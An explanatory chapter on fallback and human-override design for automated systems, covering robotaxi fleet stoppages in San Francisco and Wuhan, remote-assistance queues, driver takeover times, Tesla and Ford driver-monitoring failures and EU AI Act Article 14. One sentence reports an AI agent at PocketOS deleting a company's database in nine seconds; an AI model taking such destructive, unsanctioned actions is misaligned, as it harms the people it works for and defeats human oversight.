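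A product needs a fail-operational design when it cannot reach an acceptable state without the function that has failed. Stolte and colleagues call a system "fail-degraded" if it keeps working at reduced performance, which is often enough. For example, a car that has lost its main computer can abandon the trip, but it must still be able to steer and brake until it has stopped somewhere acceptable.

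Designers can work out how long the backup must last. The European Union's rules set a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² for a normal minimal risk manoeuvre. From 30 m/s, a car braking at that rate takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop. Even if the plan is to stop in the lane, the brakes, the steering and some view of the road must work for that long. A motorway truck that must drive 2 kilometres to the next exit at 15 m/s needs working backups for more than two minutes. A battery that powers the steering for 60 seconds would be more than enough for stopping in the lane, but dangerously short for reaching the exit.

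Kröger and Brettin also suggest not driving where there is no acceptable place to stop. A company could keep its trucks off a long bridge without a shoulder until their backups can last the whole crossing. This restricts the service, but it avoids relying on a fallback that stops a truck in a live lane.

### Four products compared

The same four options apply to products that do not drive. The table lists one failure for each product and who it could harm.

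| Product and failure | Stop or do nothing | Continue | Move aside or do less | Hand over | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City robotaxi loses a sensor | Drivers behind, and patients whose ambulance it blocks | People in the road | Anyone beside the car whom it cannot see | People nearby, if remote staff answer late | Pull over slowly if the way is clear, otherwise stop |
| Motorway truck loses its main computer | Drivers approaching at high speed | Everyone ahead of it | People on the shoulder | Other drivers, since nobody is in the cab | Drive slowly on backups to a wide shoulder or exit |
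| Voice-controlled door lock cannot tell who spoke | A resident left outside | Everyone in the home, if it opens for a burglar | A resident who has forgotten the code it asks for | A resident without a key | Stay locked from outside, but always open by hand from inside |
| Phone detects a possible crash and the user does not respond | An injured person who cannot call | Other emergency callers, if the alarm is false | An injured person, through the delay of a countdown | An unconscious user whom it asks to decide | Sound an alarm, count down briefly, then call |

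The table's choice for the robotaxi assumes no collision has occurred. After a collision, the robotaxi should stay where it is unless traffic makes that more dangerous than moving. The truck needs a fail-operational design most, because if it stops in its lane, other drivers approach a heavy obstacle at motorway speed.

When the power or internet connection fails, the door lock should stay locked from the outside but open from the inside. If it unlocked completely, a burglar could get in by cutting either one, and if it locked on both sides, residents could be trapped in a fire. A mechanical handle on the inside lets residents out without power, a connection or speech recognition, and an ordinary key lets them in without the assistant.

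### False emergency calls from ski slopes

Apple added crash detection to its phones and watches in 2022. The device sounds an alarm after a suspected car crash and calls emergency services if the user does not cancel. During the following ski season, falls and sudden stops on the slopes set it off, and dispatchers near some American resorts received dozens of false calls in a weekend. Skiers often did not notice the alarm under thick clothing.

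A dispatcher cannot ignore a silent call, because the caller may be unconscious. The dispatcher listens, calls back and, if nobody answers, may have to send ski patrol to the phone's location. If a small centre gets 40 false calls in a day and each takes three minutes, dispatchers lose two hours. If one call in five also sends a patroller on a half-hour search, patrollers lose four hours. Most seriously, someone with a real emergency may have to wait.

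Staying silent is not a safe default either. A driver alone in a ditch at night may have no other way to get help. When the robotaxi hit the woman on a busy street, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did.

The designer can reduce false calls without removing the feature. On a ski slope, the phone could require stronger evidence of a crash, make the alarm louder and allow more time to cancel. A longer countdown adds little risk there, because other skiers are usually nearby, but the phone should keep the shorter countdown on a road. It could also send dispatchers the reason for the alert and the user's recent speed, so they can distinguish a skier who fell and carried on from a driver who has not moved since the impact.

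## When the fallback fails across a whole fleet

A fallback that is safe for one car can be dangerous when hundreds of cars use it at the same time. Suppose an ambulance has to drive along 20 of a district's 1,000 street blocks, and each stopped robotaxi obstructs a different block. If five robotaxis have stopped, about 10% of such routes are obstructed, and the ambulance can usually take the next street instead. If 200 have stopped, about 99% of routes are obstructed, and the next street may well be obstructed too.

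Unrelated faults would almost never stop that many cars at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops for 15 minutes once every 250 hours. On average, one car is stopped at any moment, and ten or more are stopped at once only about one ten-millionth of the time. But the cars in a fleet share software, maps, a cloud service, phone networks, support staff and the weather. As with the paired braking units in the beta-factor model, nearly all the risk of a mass stoppage comes from these shared causes.

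### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and, at its worst, affected 130,000 customers. The utility PG&E blamed a substation fire. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also ask remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to go. These staff answer a car's questions from a distance but do not continuously drive it.

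Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days later. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in their requests for confirmation. Staff fell behind, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

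Michele Riva, a passenger, described his ride in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). The car drove normally through quieter streets, then stopped without notice at a busy junction where many people were crossing, a minute from his destination. Riva called customer support, but the power cut had overloaded the passengers' helpline as well as the cars'. So many other passengers were calling that he gave up after about three minutes and walked home.

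Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves so they would not block emergency vehicles. It also promised to improve its emergency planning with the city and to give the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

The 7,000 figure includes only successful crossings. Waymo's account omits the number of cars that stopped, the number of requests and the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith asks the company to be much more forthcoming about what happened, what it does not yet know and when it has made each fix.

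Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested three possibilities. The phone networks might have failed too, the cars might have rejected every staff suggestion, or the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's account fits the third best, although a simple shortage of staff would also explain it. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may therefore clear a car that still cannot move because the car in front of it is waiting for help.

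On SAE's scale, a Level 3 car needs a person to take over when prompted, while a Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without one. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. For four years he has been pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

### How the queue grows

Suppose ten remote assistants each take a minute per request, so together they can handle 600 an hour. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 300 requests an hour and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 1,000 an hour, the queue grows by 400 an hour. After half an hour, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait 20 minutes for an answer. The company would have had no warning from ordinary operation, when the staff were idle half the time.

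The real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the 1,000 requests an hour come from 800 cars, so that each moving car sends 1.25 an hour. After half an hour, about 150 cars are waiting, and the queue later levels off at 320. The other 480 cars then send 480 × 1.25 = 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can clear. At that point 40% of the fleet is stopped in traffic, and a new request waits 32 minutes.

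Stopped cars may also block the road for others, creating more requests. If this doubles the rate at which moving cars need help, the queue levels off at 560 of the 800 cars.

When the lights come back on and requests return to their usual rate, staff need almost another hour to clear a queue of 320. They could clear it much faster if each car withdrew its question once the signal was working again, and this feature would be inexpensive to add.

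### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Wuhan was the service's largest fully driverless area in China.

Wuhan's traffic police said reports began coming in at 8:57 p.m. (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). In their notice, they made a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said that passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt, and they were still investigating the cause (FintecDaily, 2026, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆*).

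Press reports go much further. The Chinese news site ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that about 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, including the city's second and third ring roads. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were, and that several drivers behind them could not avoid hitting them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours before traffic police arrived, because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help.

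One passenger told reporters that the system hung up each time he pressed the button, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another waited ten minutes before pressing the button and got an answer within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out, and the door opened normally. Getting out was riskier on an elevated ring road. Spooky reports that some passengers stayed inside because they were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and that others could not open the doors at all.

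Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that Apollo Go had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not published the cause or what it had changed to improve the system. Baidu had also not answered questions that another Chinese outlet sent on 26 August. The agent's remark about a network fault supports the press explanation, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed it.

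The cars returned to three outer districts in early August. On 18 August Apollo Go updated its terms of use to list network failures, lost communications and power failures as known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride. The stoppage may have hurt other companies too. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July.

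If the press explanation is right, more remote assistants would have made little difference in Wuhan, because the cars could not connect to them. The company would have needed crews on the road. If ten crews each took 20 minutes to reach and move a car, clearing 100 cars would take 200 minutes, so the last passengers would wait more than three hours.

### The Chinese standard

China was already writing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems when the cars stopped. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a February draft that would require a Level 3 car to carry out a minimal risk strategy if its driver ignored a request to take over. The strategy could include moving out of the way of traffic. According to EVMagz, the draft allowed remote assistance for Level 4 cars.

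The drafters completed a version for approval on 16 June, after the Wuhan stoppage. According to ifeng, it requires a car to use its onboard system to carry out a reasonable strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and does not allow the car to rely on remote staff to resolve the problem.

Regulators approved the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the industry ministry's notice, in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. The standard also sets requirements for when and how a car carries out its minimal risk strategy. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. The notice does not mention the June rule on failed communication, so it does not show whether the wording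 changed before approval.

The June rule addresses the reported cause of the Wuhan stoppage, but much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" strategy, because a car that stops in the fast lane is also acting without remote help. A useful test would be to disconnect cars at many points along a ring road and record how far each one drives, where it stops and whether a passenger could get out there safely.

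### Whether Waymo's fixes helped

Waymo's cars caused another large stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing. The bridge was closed, crowds were leaving and many people had lost phone service. Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles, while one witness counted about 20 in a single jam.

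Koopman told the station that a car without communications "can't get the help, and it's stuck". He added that the company has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Waymo replied that it took such situations seriously and was committed to learning from them. The report does not establish that lost communications stopped these cars, and human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. But the cars that ran out of power could not even pull over. A company can reduce this risk by sending cars to crowded events with enough charge for several hours of waiting, though they would spend more time charging and carry fewer passengers.

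During a storm on 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that one car blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused service throughout the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping completely, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

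Five days later, with more storms and very high tides forecast, Waymo stopped service before the weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, and the mayor welcomed the decision.

These events don't show whether the main fix from December worked, because it concerned dark traffic lights and the later problems came from crowds and floods. Waymo had also promised better emergency planning, which did not prevent the July stoppage. It got better at deciding when to withdraw its cars. In December it paused after its cars had added to the gridlock. On 18 November it cut back before the flooding but still left cars on streets that flooded, and on 23 November it stopped before the storm. Fewer cars on the road probably meant fewer stranded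 ones, but the events are too different for the counts to prove it.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies some remedies to the earlier queue to show how much each helps. It assumes the same power cut, in which each moving car sends 1.25 requests an hour unless the remedy changes that rate.

| Change | Requests per hour at first | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Wait for a new request |
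|---|---|---|---|
| None (800 cars, ten staff) | 1,000 | 320 | 32 minutes |
| Five more staff | 1,000 | 80 | About 5 minutes |
| Fleet of 600 cars | 750 | 120 | 12 minutes |
| Cars settle half the cases themselves | 500 | Few | Short |

Letting cars decide more for themselves helps the most here, and it is the only change in the table that still works when communications fail. It also removes a check that may catch mistakes. Suppose confirmations prevent one dangerous crossing in 50,000. On a day with 7,000 crossings, dropping all confirmations would then have about a one in seven chance of leading to a dangerous crossing. That may be worse than some traffic jams, and the risk is probably higher at junctions full of pedestrians, such as the one where Riva's car stopped.

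A car can keep most of the benefit of confirmations by asking staff only when they can answer quickly. If the expected wait is more than a minute or two, it could turn off before the junction, take a quieter route or park. It should choose before it reaches a place where waiting blocks other people. The outage information that Waymo promised to give its cars also comes over a network, so each car needs to store it in case the connection fails.

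Staggered responses help when the cars are working but a shared service is not. Suppose 100 cars lose their cloud connection for two minutes. If they all stop at once, they become 100 obstructions, and staff may have to restart each one. If each car can drive safely on its own for at least five minutes, none of them needs to stop. In a longer outage, each car could start looking for a parking place at a random time between five and 15 minutes after losing the connection, so that about ten cars leave traffic each minute instead of 100 at once. Until then, the cars would be driving with no one to ask for help, which is acceptable only if they can handle ordinary traffic alone. A car that has just had a collision should not use this delay.

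The same reasoning applies to software updates. If a company installs an update on 5% of its cars first, a bad update stops 50 cars in a fleet of 1,000. But a fix for a dangerous fault then takes longer to reach the other 950.

Spare staff are expensive because the company needs them on only a few days a year. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five employees, so the five extra seats in the table mean about 25 people. On-call staff would cost less, but they need training and regular practice. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the San Francisco power cut that the government should regulate remote operations and require backup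 for them in a catastrophe. Smith points out that police and fire crews already do some of this work at public expense. In his view, first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising robotaxis.

Regulators can also limit the size of a fleet by the number of staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to China's rules, describes measures that Shanghai adopted in October for test and demonstration vehicles. The measures require one remote safety officer per car, or one for up to three cars with official approval, and the company must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. If three cars share an officer and each request takes a minute, the last car waits two minutes when all three stop at once. But a fleet of 1,000 cars would need at least 334 officers on duty, which would lose much of the saving from removing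 the drivers. The ratio also doesn't help a car that cannot connect, although the company must still send someone to it within 15 minutes.

A cap on the number of cars in one district would be cheaper. It would not reduce the share of cars that stop, but it would leave more streets open for ambulances and shorten the queue. Passengers would wait longer for rides, especially after large events, when a company most wants to send extra cars.

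Withdrawing cars early when a storm is forecast does not affect service on ordinary days, but forecasts are often wrong. If a company pauses for a day on each of ten storm forecasts and only two bring floods, it loses eight days of service it could have provided. A fleet of 1,000 cars giving 20 rides a day each would lose 160,000 rides. Some of those passengers may have no other way to reach work or a hospital, and the problem grows as more people give up their own cars. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence, as well as for lost communications and overwhelmed assistants. A company could lose fewer rides by avoiding only the streets likely to flood. Power cuts and earthquakes come without such warning, so cars also need to be able to find a safe place to stop without help.

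## Human override

Human override means any way for a person to stop, correct or replace what an automated system is doing. Most cars with automated steering rely on the driver to take over when the software goes wrong, and cars that can find a safe place to stop without help are still rare. Override works best when the person is already paying attention and has time to act. Someone who looks up about a second before impact, as the Uber operator did in Tempe, can do very little.

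### A time budget for a rescue

To rescue a failing system, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The controls must then work, and the product must respond. These steps happen roughly one after another, so their combined time must be shorter than the time between the first sign of trouble and the point when harm becomes unavoidable.

Takeover time is the person's share of that total. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stopped lorry and can brake at 7 m/s². Once the driver brakes, the car needs another 20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres to stop.

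| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Warning needed | Result if the warning comes 6 seconds (120 metres) ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 40 m | 69 m | 3.4 seconds | Stops 51 m short |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 129 m | 6.4 seconds | Hits the lorry at 11 m/s (25 mph) |
| 10 seconds | 200 m | 229 m | 11.4 seconds | Hits the lorry at full speed |

A quick response does not help if the controls do not work. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the pilots switched off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down. They then had to adjust the tail by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel that moved it.

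### How long drivers take

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviews earlier experiments, in which drivers typically had about six seconds of warning and took about three seconds to respond. Most of those experiments put drivers under time pressure, so Eriksson and Stanton tested take-overs without it. They asked 26 people to take control from an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes while only watching the road and sometimes while doing another task.

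The typical driver took about four and a half seconds to resume control of an automated car when watching the road, and about six when busy with another task. Busy drivers' times also varied more. Eureka Magazine reports that individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

The longest times probably overstate how long drivers would take in an emergency, since nobody had told the participants to hurry. But other conditions made the task easier. They were all between 20 and 52 years old, and each got a clear request to take over. When a car's software fails without detecting the fault, the driver has to notice the problem unaided, which can take much longer.

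The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average. Suppose two designs both average 5 seconds. With the first, every driver takes between 4 and 6 seconds. With the second, 90% of drivers take 4 seconds and 10% take 14. If drivers have 7 seconds before they must brake, everyone using the first design takes over in time, but one in ten people using the second is too late.

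A designer should decide what share of responses may be late and set the warning time to stay within that limit. If the limit is one in 1,000, finding the right warning time will take thousands of trials, far more than 26 drivers can provide. The car also needs a fallback for drivers who don't respond at all.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants. Designers automated as much as they could because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which were often the hardest. They also had to monitor the automation and take over when it failed.

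Automation makes people worse at taking over a process and at monitoring it. Operators who seldom control a process by hand lose the skill, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and the work demands more skill. They also know less about the current state of the process than if they had been controlling it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

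A better system can be more dangerous for a while because the people supervising it become less alert. Suppose a car's software makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 miles, and its alert driver misses 1% of these mistakes. The car then crashes once in 100,000 miles. An update cuts the mistakes to one in 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and now misses 20% of them, so the car crashes twice as often, once in 50,000 miles. If the software improves to one mistake in a million miles, the car is ten times safer than at the start even if the driver misses every mistake. The most dangerous stage is therefore the middle one, when the software is good enough for drivers to trust but they still need to correct its mistakes.

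Research on real driving fits the first part of this argument. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a comparison by Reagan and colleagues (2025) of older and newer driver-assistance systems from the same manufacturer. The newer systems steered for longer without interruption, and their drivers spent considerably more time on other activities. Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded people driving with a system that required hands on the wheel. On average, the system warned drivers about taking their hands off the wheel once every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Hand position is an imperfect measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while daydreaming or watch the road with both hands in their lap.

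Neither result shows that assisted driving causes more crashes overall. The software may prevent enough ordinary mistakes to outweigh the lost attention. But a company can't assume that a driver who supervised an early version carefully will supervise a later one equally well.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. The more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. Despite its name, FSD requires a driver who is ready to take over at any moment.

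Autopilot originally judged whether drivers were attentive by sensing the small forces of their hands on the steering wheel. On a 2016 trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB asked carmakers to find a better method.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all its cars on US roads, to improve how Autopilot kept drivers attentive. The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks on where drivers used automatic steering, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA had found 211 crashes in which a Tesla using driver assistance hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

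In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether Tesla's update was enough. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's early tests had raised concerns. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional and easy for drivers to reverse. This defeats the purpose of a safeguard against inattention, because the drivers who most need the warnings may also be the most annoyed by them.

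### The Benavides verdict

One Autopilot crash led to a large jury award. In 2019 a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at a T-junction in the Florida Keys and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault. He was looking for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame and told it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

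Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports Tesla's first challenge to the verdict. The judge rejected it on 20 February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision (Bolado, 2026, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

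The jury's split of the blame is a reasonable way to think about such designs, whatever the appeals court decides. A driver can deserve most of the blame while the product still makes the mistake more likely or its effects worse. A design review should address the product's share, because the company can change its product much more easily than its customers' behavior.

### Tesla's supervised driving software

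FSD now raises the same question on more complicated roads. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using it. Carrier Management (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and then crashed. A driver who sees the red light may wait for the car to brake until it is too late to stop it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA also upgraded its investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Even a driver who needs only 2 seconds to react requires 3.4 seconds of warning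 at 45 mph. Tesla calculated that a newer version of its visibility check might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Some drivers may not be watching at all. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News counted 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that drivers can sometimes get past the company's monitoring. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on federal records. The records list the system as engaged but do not establish that it caused the crashes, and redactions make the causes hard for outsiders to judge.

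Tesla replies that both products require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. It also says that FSD is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. A fair comparison would use similar cars on similar roads and include crashes that happened just after a driver took over.

Tesla's safety claim could be right even if drivers supervise the software poorly, because the software may prevent more crashes than inattentive drivers fail to prevent. Telling drivers to stay attentive is a weaker defence, because it makes them responsible without helping them concentrate for hours on a car that rarely needs them to intervene.

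### Monitoring the driver

A camera that follows the driver's eyes is a better monitor than a sensor in the steering wheel, but two fatal crashes in 2024 show that it can still fail. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it feared false alarms. The emergency braking did not react either. The Ford's driver therefore had to compensate for a cruise control limitation that the owner's manual did not specifically mention.

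The camera alerted the driver when he looked away for five continuous seconds, but any glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. The NTSB concluded that the glances at the road were too short for him to recognise the hazard, but the software still classed him as attentive. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting an alert.

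The European car-safety programme Euro NCAP has a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must alert a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to this standard would probably have given him an extra alert.

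The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and looked away again after each. A monitor therefore needs a further response when warnings fail. It could slow the car gradually, increase the following distance or block the assistance from restarting for the rest of the trip.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver had been drinking and was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A camera image taken two seconds before impact showed her facing forward and holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position with another driver, the system consistently classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

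Better cameras can correct some of these errors, but they cannot detect whether a driver is thinking about the road. Another approach is to give the driver something to do. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that share the steering with the driver. These systems keep the car less precisely in the middle of its lane, and drivers pay more attention as a result. They are also less relaxing to use, so they may be hard to sell beside systems that allow hands-free driving.

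### Stops, signals and alerts

A stop control should not depend on the component it is meant to stop. A robot arm's stop button should cut power to the motors through its own circuit, without sending a request to the AI. A software agent should have a switch outside the model that ends the agent's process and cancels its credentials.

Stopping must also leave the system in a safe state. Cutting all power to a moving car could disable its power steering, and halting an agent halfway through a bank transfer could leave the money missing from both accounts. Makers of industrial machinery therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately and stopping the machine first. An agent's stop control can likewise block new actions immediately while simple software completes or reverses the current one.

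A stop control is useless if nobody can reach it in time. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, while no one was watching for it. For actions that fast, the designer has to rely on limits and backups.

People also need to know who is in control. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel, each with its own icon. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches from hands-free to hands-on mode. A driver who misses the new icon gets no visual warning to hold the wheel until 15 seconds have passed without steering input, by which time the car has travelled more than 500 metres. A sound or vibration would make the change much harder to miss.

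Partial overrides are especially confusing. In the Benavides crash, the driver took over the car's speed by pressing the accelerator, but automatic steering stayed on. A driver could easily think the car would still brake. The clearest design hands over the whole task at once. If a car must divide the task, it should indicate to the driver exactly which part it has stopped doing.

Earlier alerts give people more time to react but are less accurate. To help the driver who needs 10 seconds at 45 mph, the car must warn them 229 metres before the obstacle. At that distance it will raise more false alarms, because its sensors are less certain and many hazards move away before the car arrives. A designer can start with a mild prompt to look up and save the loud alarm for when the danger is clearer. But people still learn to ignore repeated false prompts, much as they learn to ignore frequent confirmation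 prompts.

### When to limit override

People sometimes override a system that is right. Suppose an emergency braking system activates 1,000 times, 10 of them wrongly. If drivers cancel 90% of the wrong activations and 10% of the right ones, they correct 9 mistakes and cause 99. At the same rates, drivers would correct more mistakes than they cause with the monitor from the earlier example, which brakes needlessly 180 times for each real danger. For every 10 real dangers, they would cancel 1,620 needless stops and one necessary stop.

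The second result doesn't settle the matter, because the one wrong cancellation could kill someone, while most needless stops are only annoying. A reasonable design ignores a light touch on the pedal but lets the driver cancel braking with a firm, deliberate action. An override should take more effort as the system becomes more accurate.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 suggests a similar limit on acceleration. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was using FSD on a street with a 30 mph limit when its driver overrode the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight through a junction where it had to turn and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The findings are preliminary, and the agency has not determined the probable cause.

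A car with speed-limit data could block acceleration far beyond the limit, at least while driver assistance is on. But a driver may need full power to escape a lorry that is about to hit the car, and maps sometimes show the wrong limit. Allowing a brief burst of extra speed would be enough for most escapes without letting the car reach 70 mph on a residential street. The NTSB similarly recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use and stop drivers from setting the system's speed too far above the limit.

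### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

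- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is behaving unusually
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

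The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle-safety rules. It also does not cover most voice assistants, because they are not high-risk.

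Article 14 does not specify how much time a reviewer gets or the minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could give a recruiter an override button and 200 rankings to check in an hour, or 18 seconds each. To test this oversight, the company can mix rankings it knows to be wrong with the real ones and count how many of the wrong ones the recruiter rejects. Anthropic ran a similar test with a coding agent's dangerous commands.

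## Deciding whether the system is safe enough

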